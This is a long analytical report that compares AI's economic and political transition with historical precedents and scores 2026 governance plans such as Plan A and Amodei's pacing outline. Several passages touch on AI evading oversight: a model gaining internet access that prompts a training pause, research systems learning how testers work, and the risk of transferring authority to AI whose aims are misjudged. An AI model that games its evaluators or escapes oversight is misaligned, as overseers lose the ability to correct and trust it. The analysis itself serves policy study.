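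Fishlow (2003) explains in *Alexander Gerschenkron* that the substitutes varied with how far behind a country was. Britain could rely largely on markets. In Germany large new banks supplied the capital, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state did. Countries that started later also tended to build bigger plants, favour heavy industry over consumer goods, and use more coercion to hold down consumption and free money for investment.

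Countries that borrow a technology can avoid mistakes that others have already made. A Meiji official who ordered French silk machinery knew that it would make silk. Nobody knows which designs for AI systems more capable than today's will work, or whether their developers will be able to control them. A government that speeds up catch-up therefore knows what it is working towards, but one that speeds up development at the frontier doesn't. This makes Britain the closest industrial precedent for the leading AI developers, since it industrialised first and its workers waited decades for wages to rise quickly.

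However, most countries and nearly all firms will adopt AI that others have developed, so the older lesson may hold for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, small and medium-sized enterprises employ 60 percent of the world's workers, and many of these firms lack the expertise, computing equipment or money to use AI. Gerschenkron described missing prerequisites of this kind, and a state could help supply them.

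Language is another difference. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) finds only weak correlations between a region's general level of development and the AI resources, such as datasets, for its languages. Economic growth alone may therefore not produce these resources. A government could pay for such data, much as the Meiji government paid translators.

A Japanese mill owner who bought British spinning machines could keep running them if relations with Britain soured, but a firm that rents access to an AI model depends on its supplier every day. Models with downloadable weights reduce this dependence. Fishlow criticises Gerschenkron for paying too little attention to the domestic interests that compete to control an interventionist state, and to countries that tried to catch up and failed. Adopters can still learn from Gerschenkron to borrow and adapt,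 but his successful cases don't show that a strong state will usually manage to do so.

### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, imagine the discoveries and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis, which actually lasted 13 days, is over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

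People can't think or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions keep to a fixed calendar. A tenfold speed-up in technology would therefore leave them less time to respond to each change, rather than just making the same events happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology changing at its usual rate while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

They expect something like this to happen because AI could soon do much of the world's research. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. By their estimate, the computing power available for running AI models grows 2.5-fold each year, and each unit of it does ten times as much work as the year before, so the total grows

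2.5 × 10 = 25-fold a year

Growth at this rate would be easy to overlook at first. Suppose AI contributes 1 percent as much research effort as people do. A year later it contributes about a quarter as much, and a year after that almost six times as much.

The argument is weak where it infers progress from research effort. A million extra researchers can't make a clinical trial finish sooner or share one particle accelerator productively. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and predict that progress will speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

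Results from the autumn of 2026 fit that prediction. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a late-stage trial a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026).

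Lessons about careful decision-making are most at risk from faster change. President Kennedy's advisers had days to test their first analogies and discard them. If technology changed ten times as fast as it does now, the six to eighteen months needed to prepare a Danish consensus conference would bring as much change as five to fifteen years do today. Union contracts that set a procedure in advance would be less affected.

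### Why adoption could still take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, innovation in products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did, however quickly the methods improve.

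Factory owners first used electricity to replace a steam engine with one large motor, which changed little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This required new buildings and new skills, and took about forty years. On this view, the slow part of adopting AI is reorganising work around it. The International AI Safety Report gives an example from medicine, where systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors.

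Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling advanced AI transformative and saying that adapting to it would need "dramatic institutional change". They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace, and they criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. But their call for institutional change brings them closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also want governments to reform slow institutions in advance.

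### Capability and use in late 2026

Recent figures show how far AI's abilities and people's use of them have diverged. The mathematics scores below are for FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard test, and come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The employee figures are from the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) and Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), and the profit figure is from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026).

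| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on the hardest FrontierMath problems | About 5% | 97.6%, on a revised version |
| US employees who use AI at work | 40% | 53% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | About the same as in 2026 | 37% |

Gallup found that only 16 percent of US employees use AI every day. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), but more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, told a meeting of American historians that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", as he recounts in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026).

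This adoption is still fast by historical standards. The Anthropic report notes that AI reached in two years a level of use that the internet took about five years to reach, partly because AI runs on computers and networks that people already have. Slow effects on profit don't show that a technology is unimportant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the figures are consistent with slow integration, but also with the start of a "J-curve", in which firms spend time and money reorganising before productivity rises. People who expect rapid change add that more capable AI systems, unlike electric motors, could learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems.

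Makrehchi proposes several tests for telling ordinary progress from a break with the past, and two of them now give different results. One is whether simple scaling models still predict AI's performance. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's records to study pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. It calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The other test is whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years, or whether AI overwhelms them within months. So far, the employment and profit figures look like ordinary adaptation.

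Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about workplaces, and MacAskill and Moorhouse about research. Which view matters more depends on how many people have to adopt AI before it has a given effect. A new diagnostic tool does little good until thousands of clinics use it, but an AI that designs a weapon or a better AI needs only one user. The history of electricity and the Luddites is therefore still a useful guide to AI's effects on jobs and wages, but much less useful for predicting its effects in laboratories and armies.

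Slow adoption may even be desirable. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy that can absorb only so much displacement at a time. Faster adoption brings the gains from AI sooner but raises the costs of adjustment. Let *g* measure how much the technology improves output, *B* the accumulated benefit for each unit of *g*, and *C* the cost of displacement. A slower path is better than immediate adoption if

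g < (C immediate − C slower) / (B immediate − B slower)

Suppose immediate adoption gives *B* = 10 and *C* = 9, while a slower path gives *B* = 8 and *C* = 3. The threshold for *g* is then 6/2 = 3. If *g* is 2, immediate adoption is worth 2 × 10 − 9 = 11 and the slower path 2 × 8 − 3 = 13. If *g* is 4, immediate adoption is worth 31 and the slower path 29. The threshold depends on how well a society has prepared, so retraining and income support could make faster adoption worthwhile. Such a calculation would have helped the handloom weavers only if it had included their losses.

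### Machines that act for themselves

AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own and do original research, whereas power looms had no aims and nuclear reactors could not design better reactors. AI systems might therefore learn any new tasks that the technology creates. Displaced British workers did not have to compete with machines for such tasks.

In a paper he presented at the Hoover Institution, Matthew Lowenstein compares people in a world of superintelligent AI to horses. He argues that neither trade nor competition among superintelligent AIs would necessarily protect people, although economists often reassure workers with Ricardo's theory that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

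Advanced AI could displace human workers the way tractors displaced horses. A tractor could replace a horse without outperforming it at every task, as long as it made the horse's work worth less than the cost of its feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can own property and make laws, so they can still decide who owns AI and how to share what it produces.

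*Precedents for the Unprecedented* answers the claim that goal-seeking machines have no history by listing thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong and pairing each with cases in which a similar pattern has already done serious harm. Earlier machines had no goals, so these precedents have to come mainly from people, organisations and animals. Some episodes from earlier sections are more useful as precedents of this kind than as comparisons between technologies. Chinese officials inflated harvest reports to win favour, and Japan's army escaped civilian control once the founders of the Meiji state had died. In both cases, people delegated power to agents who had different aims and knew more than their supervisors did.

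Narayanan and Kapoor reject this line of thought. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies, expect controlling it to make up a growing share of human work, and consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in training gives some support to both sides, because the company could still stop its systems but felt the need to do so after a model gained internet access.

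Past experience with human agents remains relevant. South Korea's planners judged firms by exports because exports were hard to fake, and developers who test AI systems also need measures that are hard to fake. Finding them may be harder for developers, since a system that does research might learn how its testers work.

### Who pays for AI

The historian Adam Tooze objects to comparing AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Trump administration has linked its Genesis Mission for AI to that project. In an essay for the Financial Times, which Al Bayan published in Arabic, Tooze argues that the bomb was a model of state industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of private companies' search engines and advertising systems. Technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race intensified.

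In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that the stock market would not have crashed if the US government had wound down the Manhattan Project. The project cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year. Tooze reports in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026) that the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects investment in data centres and related AI infrastructure to total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Much of the money is borrowed, and lenders are relying on revenues that AI companies have yet to earn, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026).

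Private finance also affects whom people believe. Oppenheimer had no financial stake in the atomic bomb, but when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and called for slower development, critics suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their companies' market position.

This is a strong objection to the Manhattan Project as a precedent, but other episodes resemble AI's finances more closely. McWilliams (2026), in *The economics of the AI boom are actually quite old-fashioned*, asks how long a sector that spends so much and earns so little can keep borrowing. Investors in British railways faced the same question in the 1840s. They put about 7 percent of national income into railways in 1847 alone, and many lost heavily when share prices collapsed, though the tracks remained. Parliament also had to authorise each company's route, so the railways' dependence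 on private money did not prevent public control.

Lessons about how a state stops its own programme therefore apply poorly to AI, while lessons about governing private industries apply better. Germany's coal exit, for example, showed that owners may demand a great deal of money to close plants early. Private finance strengthens the case for acting before investment grows, because each further trillion dollars means more people would lose from a slowdown.

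Tooze also objects more generally that historical analogies console people. When people are uncertain, they compare the present to a past episode that ended reassuringly, often without mentioning the ending. Comparing a politician to the fascists of the 1930s reminds people of a movement that lost, and comparing AI to the nuclear arms race reminds them of a danger the world survived. Tooze worries that this makes people underestimate how new their situation is.

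Tooze is right that many popular analogies are comforting, but some of those in the AI debate are bleak, such as the fate of the horse and Perry's warships. Tooze himself describes the present as a mixture of *Dr. Strangelove* and two films about Wall Street, which suggests how hard it is to think about something new without familiar stories.

### Few cases and known endings

A close resemblance between AI and an earlier technology is weak evidence if people choose their cases badly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Lessons of History*, the law professor Matthew Tokson examines both optimistic and dismissive uses of history. Optimists infer that AI will improve people's lives because earlier technologies did. Schlott, for example, calls history "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented. Dismissive writers infer from history that fears about AI are exaggerated. Bhide (2024), in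 *The Boring Truth About AI*, argues that AI is more like telephones and vaccines, which developed gradually, than like nuclear weapons. Businesses may still be adopting AI gradually, but its abilities are no longer improving gradually.

Both inferences are less reliable when people pick examples whose outcomes they already know. Quillette's *the fallacy of techno optimism* (2019) criticises a podcast for mocking old fears about the telephone, the bicycle and the novel on the grounds that "We love them". Early critics of leaded petrol and asbestos, however, were right.

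Societies abandon many harmful technologies, so the ones still in use understate how often new technologies proved harmful. Suppose 100 inventions caused alarm, 20 of them proved seriously harmful, and people later abandoned 15 of those 20. Someone who looked only at the remaining 85 would find 5 harmful inventions, or about 6 percent, although the rate among the original 100 was 20 percent.

Pessimists and planners both choose cases by how they turned out. Scott chose state projects that had failed, Gerschenkron mostly chose countries that had industrialised, and AI Impacts set out to find technologies that people had successfully resisted. A fairer method is to choose cases by what people knew when they had to decide. Kline and Moretti came close to this when they compared the region served by the Tennessee Valley Authority with regions where Congress had considered creating similar authorities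 but never did.

The number of cases is small however one chooses them. Makrehchi lists seven great disruptions, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that societies absorbed them all and that history contains no true singularity. Suppose each of the seven had carried a 10 percent chance of permanent catastrophe. The chance of escaping every time would have been

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

The chance of seven escapes in a row would then be about 50%, so the record can't rule out a risk of that size. The calculation also treats the seven cases as comparable and independent, which they weren't.

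The record of past upheavals is also biased because survivors wrote it. A disaster that killed everyone would have left no historian to record it. The same bias affects the record of smaller disasters, though less severely. Makrehchi counts the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, among the changes that states and markets absorbed. But the societies already in the Americas did not absorb it, and disease, war and enslavement killed most of their people.

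Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that the main debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about technological change rather than disagreements about the technology itself. This seems partly right, since Bhide and MacAskill would read the same adoption figures differently. But some of the disagreement can be tested against evidence, because both camps have predicted how fast research and adoption will go.

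Historical cases are better evidence of how something can happen than of how often it happens. The Chinese famine is enough by itself to show how fixed quotas and frightened officials can turn a poor harvest into mass starvation. We would need many comparable cases to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past technologies, as well as a way to count the societies that left no record.

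## Do present plans for an AI transition meet the conditions that history suggests?

Past planned changes of technology, some of which went well and others badly, suggest six conditions for a successful transition, but they don't give the odds of a good outcome for AI. People proposed several plans for AI in 2026, and none clearly meets all six conditions.

### Six conditions

1. **A known destination.** Meiji officials bought machinery that already worked in Europe, so they knew what it would do.
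2. **An authority that can bind all the relevant actors.** The Tokugawa shogunate could enforce gun controls throughout Japan, but nobody could make the Soviet Union accept the American plan for atomic energy in 1946.
3. **Enough time.** Germany allowed up to 19 years for its exit from coal, while English handloom weavers lost more than half their pay in 14.
4. **A way to detect and correct errors.** South Korea's planners watched export sales and cut back when new plants stood idle, but Mao dismissed the minister who warned him about the Great Leap Forward.
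5. **Compensation for losers.** Japan's samurai got bonds and new careers, while tenant farmers displaced by the Tennessee Valley Authority got little or nothing.
6. **Participation with real power.** Union contracts on AI bind employers, whereas Denmark's parliament could ignore its citizens' panels and eventually stopped paying for them.

Some countries modernised without meeting all six conditions. Meiji Japan and South Korea industrialised with very little participation, so a transition can succeed economically without it. Participation is on the list because the people those governments excluded, such as farmers and mill workers, bore much of the hardship. The six conditions are drawn from so few episodes that a plan could meet all of them and still fail.

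### How Plan A would work

The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (subtitled *Plan A*), published in July 2026. The group's forecasters, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier written *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people read it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The new scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. In it, superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) is delayed from 2030 to 2040.

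In the Plan A scenario, a series of alarming AI models convinces the US government that it is losing control. It won't slow down alone because it fears China would overtake it, so in 2029 the two countries agree to slow down together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that the scenario assumes wise American leaders but gives China motives meant to be realistic. China shares the United States' fears about AI and is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

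Because neither country trusts the other, the agreement relies on tracking the chips that run AI.

1. Inspectors from both countries monitor the few companies that design and make AI chips, and check that new chips go only to licensed buyers.
2. The two governments find existing chips by using sales records and looking for large data centres.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.

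The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country with 10 million chips could therefore still hide 150,000, but the group calculates that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The equipment for monitoring the data centres would take another year or two to develop.

If the only legal place for a large stock of AI chips is a licensed data centre, inspectors who find such a stock anywhere else don't have to work out what its owner intended. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report used similar reasoning in 1946.

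Companies would keep training and selling AI under a ceiling on its capabilities, which both governments would raise at the same rate. All AI research would be public, so dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders. The governments would stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI reached about the level of the most talented people. They would keep these systems in secure, closely monitored data centres and use them to work on making more capable AI safe. Astral Codex Ten allows about ten years for this pause, although in the scenario itself the pause ends around 2040.

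AI at that level could do most white-collar work, so the plan includes a citizens' dividend. It starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. This increase depends on economic growth that exceeds 100 percent in some years. By comparison, British output per worker rose by 46 percent in the sixty years to 1840.

Growth this fast could upset the balance between the two countries. Suppose the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, from the same starting point. After ten years the American economy would be larger by a factor of

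(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

The plan therefore confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all countries can inspect.

Around 2040, once researchers were very confident that AI systems shared human aims, governments would transfer some of their authority to these systems. Human leaders would keep control of everyday policy. But AI systems would control nuclear weapons, for example, and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

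### Plan A's precedents and the public's part

The AI Futures Project cites few of the historical episodes that usually appear in debates about AI. It mainly cites precedents for its method, which is to write out in detail how a policy might succeed in order to expose its weak steps. Intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic-preparedness offices all use scenarios in this way, and the American military rehearses a war over Taiwan. These examples show that scenarios are useful for testing a plan, but not that governments can carry out one this ambitious.

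The closest precedents for the agreement itself are in arms control. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal "at the most basic level". Astral Codex Ten mentions the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. It concludes that the two countries in an AI agreement should expect to have only a decade or two to get what they want from it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much longer, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But that treaty let the strongest countries keep their advantage, whereas under Plan A the United States would give up its lead.

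The public's main role is to vote. In the scenario, voters use advice from AI forecasting tools they trust and choose politicians who introduce the dividend. Other countries can join as observers, accepting little or no vote on the rules in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth. The AI Futures Project drew on discussions with experts at AI companies, policymakers and national security specialists to write the plan, but does not mention consulting unions or citizens' panels.

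One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* objected that it neglects domestic politics. The reader asked why the government wouldn't take over the AI companies if voters became as frightened of AI as the scenario assumes. The group's own *additional research for plan a* lists American domestic governance as a subject that needs more work.

Kokotajlo does not expect governments to adopt Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July interview, report that he put the chance of adoption at 5 to 20 percent and the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent even if governments adopted it. Those figures imply about a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Lawfare, which interviewed him for its podcast, notes that he has already changed his estimate of the chance of adoption.

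### The more limited plans of 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only for the tools that a slowdown would require, not for a slowdown. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a later version has 1,386 signatories. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in a comment beneath the text that the idea works only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

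In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed two days earlier.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November with an outline for a federal law. It has five parts:

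- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
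- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

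The outline's prospects are uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects AI legislation to have a better chance after Democrats take control of Congress in January, even if the White House resists.

Some companies have also slowed their own work. Besides its eleven-day pause in the autumn, OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

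The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. In September companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

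### How much time the delays would buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of these measures. The estimates are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
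| A 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months before the same two milestones |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay slightly. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies apply them to every small improvement, which is more than Amodei proposed.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reaches a similar result. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly less capable than the new one. Even the 126-day delay is about a third of a year, and Amodei argued in September that it could take an extra year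 or two to greatly reduce the risk.

The two analyses agree partly because they use the same forecasting model, so they do not confirm each other independently. Lifland also sees some value in a short wait as practice for longer ones. A company that has never held back a model from its own researchers would learn whether it can enforce such a rule.

### Scoring the plans

| Condition | Plan A | Employee letter | Amodei's outline | Companies' own pauses | White House accord |
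|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known destination | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Authority over all actors | Yes, if both countries agree | No, but asks for an international effort | American companies only | Each company binds only itself | No; voluntary |
| Enough time | Probably | No, but asks for tools to gain it | Months | Days or weeks | No set delay |
| Detecting and correcting errors | Strong at first, doubtful after the transfer to AI | Asks for better tools | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak, until auditors have standards and powers |
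| Compensation | Yes, if growth is fast enough | No | Only for harm caused by carelessness | No | No |
| Participation with real power | Elections only | No | Through Congress and the states | No | No |

Plan A only partly meets the condition of a known destination because nobody has seen the world it describes. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) calls the future course of AI highly uncertain even over a few years. But Plan A does have a nearer goal, which is AI as capable as the most talented people. Its supporters think such AI will be similar enough to today's systems for present safety methods to work reasonably well. The other plans mostly try to slow AI down or make it safer. They don't need a destination as much, because there can be good reasons to do either without knowing where AI will lead.

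Authority is the hardest condition to judge. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that even perfect monitoring wouldn't settle which country keeps the technological lead. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back, and the Soviet Union objected to the 1946 plan for a similar reason. Plan A removes that objection by offering China American algorithms and time to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject.

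Chinese and American leaders have at least started to discuss the risks. AI topped the agenda for their September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Amodei reports that the White House then took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

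Amodei's outline would be easier to enforce because it applies within one country. Parekh recounts that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. American law could not do the same to a Chinese developer. Amodei believes that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means, such as export controls on chips. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe would probably require many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead.

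Plan A would be good at detecting some errors, because research would be public and each country would inspect the other. Chips, like South Korea's exports, are hard to fake. But inspectors could count chips more easily than they could judge whether an AI system was safe, and officials would still have to decide what to do about ambiguous evidence. Correcting errors could become much harder after 2040. If researchers were wrong about an AI system's aims, governments might not be able to take back the authority they had given it.

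*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out a weakness in the present voluntary system. Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to bank examiners, but banks listen to examiners because the government can punish banks that don't. Amodei's proposed law would partly fix this by letting the government block dangerous models. Until Congress passes such a law, evaluators can report a problem but can't make a company solve it.

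Compensation would depend on how many people lose income. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three possible paths to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, nearly one in five people who do cognitive work is unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The remaining 55 percent would go to owners of capital. To restore the workers' old share, the government would have to transfer

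15 / 55 ≈ 27 percent

of the owners' income. Total pay could still rise in that scenario, because a 45 percent share is worth more than the old 60 percent once the economy has grown by a third. But an average increase wouldn't help someone who had lost a job. Plan A's dividend would cover everyone, while Amodei's outline deals with accidents and misuse and has no provision for lost wages.

Plan A's dividend also creates a problem for participation. Hollywood writers were able to win rules on AI by striking because the studios needed their work. Under Plan A, few people would have jobs, so few could threaten to strike. The public would depend on elections to protect both its income and its influence, and China has no competitive elections.

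### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through rules that would benefit established AI companies. A large company can afford risk assessments, auditors and lawyers more easily than a new rival can. The public might then accept weaker competition in return for safety measures that the industry had largely designed. Karpf supports strong regulation but also distrusts the industry's advice, and notes that Anthropic did not delay selling shares to the public despite Amodei's fears.

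Investors did not treat the latest proposals as a serious threat to profits. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced them. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Lifland's finding that Anthropic's own delays would change little.

Amodei's defenders can point out that a company mainly seeking protection would probably want one lenient federal law and less exposure to lawsuits, while Amodei proposes the opposite of both. A waiting period would also hold back the most advanced company more than its competitors, because only a model "with significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait.

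Critics who want much stricter rules, such as Lifland and Mowshowitz, support some of Amodei's proposals. This suggests that the proposals have merits apart from Anthropic's interests, though it doesn't prove that Amodei's motives are pure. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and having officials who don't depend on the companies enforce the rules. The charge of regulatory capture applies less well to Plan A, under which the leading companies would lose their secrets and dozens of competitors could catch up.

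### Would planning concentrate power?

A system that can find nearly every AI chip and license every large data centre would give governments a great deal of control, which they might use to favour loyal companies or deny powerful AI to their opponents. The Tokugawa shoguns limited guns largely to protect their own rule, and the failures of Soviet and Chinese planning were worst where nobody could oppose the planners. Under Plan A, two governments would also set the limits for the whole world.

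The AI Futures Project answers that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power much more. The winners could be "a tiny group of people, or possibly just a single individual" with sole control of superintelligent AI for several months. Plan A is meant to prevent this by making research public and spreading advanced AI among many companies and countries. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan has no single global regulator.

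This is a good answer to people who would otherwise let the race continue. It is less convincing about power within each country. Inspectors from China could reveal that the United States was training a forbidden model, but they would have no reason to protect Americans from unfair licensing decisions. That protection would require courts, elections and a free press, which Plan A assumes the United States will have and which China largely lacks.

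### Preparing for several futures

Other people would rather strengthen society's ability to adapt than commit to one long plan. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, so they think there will be time to adjust as problems appear. On this view, governments should improve cyber-defences, unemployment insurance and public health however AI develops. Such measures fit the lessons of past planning well, because they can help even when the forecast is wrong.

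Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes an attempt to work this way. In July, the organisation brought together 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations. They studied two very different futures and looked for actions that would be worth taking in 2026 in either case. Unions had a place in these discussions, which they lack in most of the plans in the table, but the participants had no power to carry out their conclusions.

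Some readers of Astral Codex Ten make the related complaint that if AI stops improving itself rapidly, governments following Plan A will have delayed useful inventions and built an elaborate system of control for nothing. Supporters answer that the two countries would raise the ceiling as fast as safety allowed, so they could speed up if the danger proved small. But each would need the other's consent, and officials who had spent years enforcing the limits might be slow to admit that the limits were unnecessary.

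Defenders of Plan A also doubt that society could adapt to very fast change. Astral Codex Ten argues that a dangerous acceleration could take only a year or two, too little time for even a competent government to respond. It adds that officials can't react sensibly without knowing what they are aiming for. Governments can still prepare for both several futures and a slowdown. The employee letter asks governments to develop the means of slowing AI before anyone has to decide whether to use them.

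### The case for stopping

Some critics think all these plans let AI advance too far. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog at 90 km/h near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 km/h after reading about the 14-day wait. Even over six more generations of Claude, such waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

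Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while people could keep using current AI systems safely. The AI Futures Project calls this approach Plan S.

Amodei considers a halt neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because delay harms people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The *Executive summary* of Plan A by an outside writer gives two further objections to a permanent pause. The pause would probably collapse within a few years or decades, and the race would resume. The longer it lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed, because better chips and methods would make such projects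 easier to hide.

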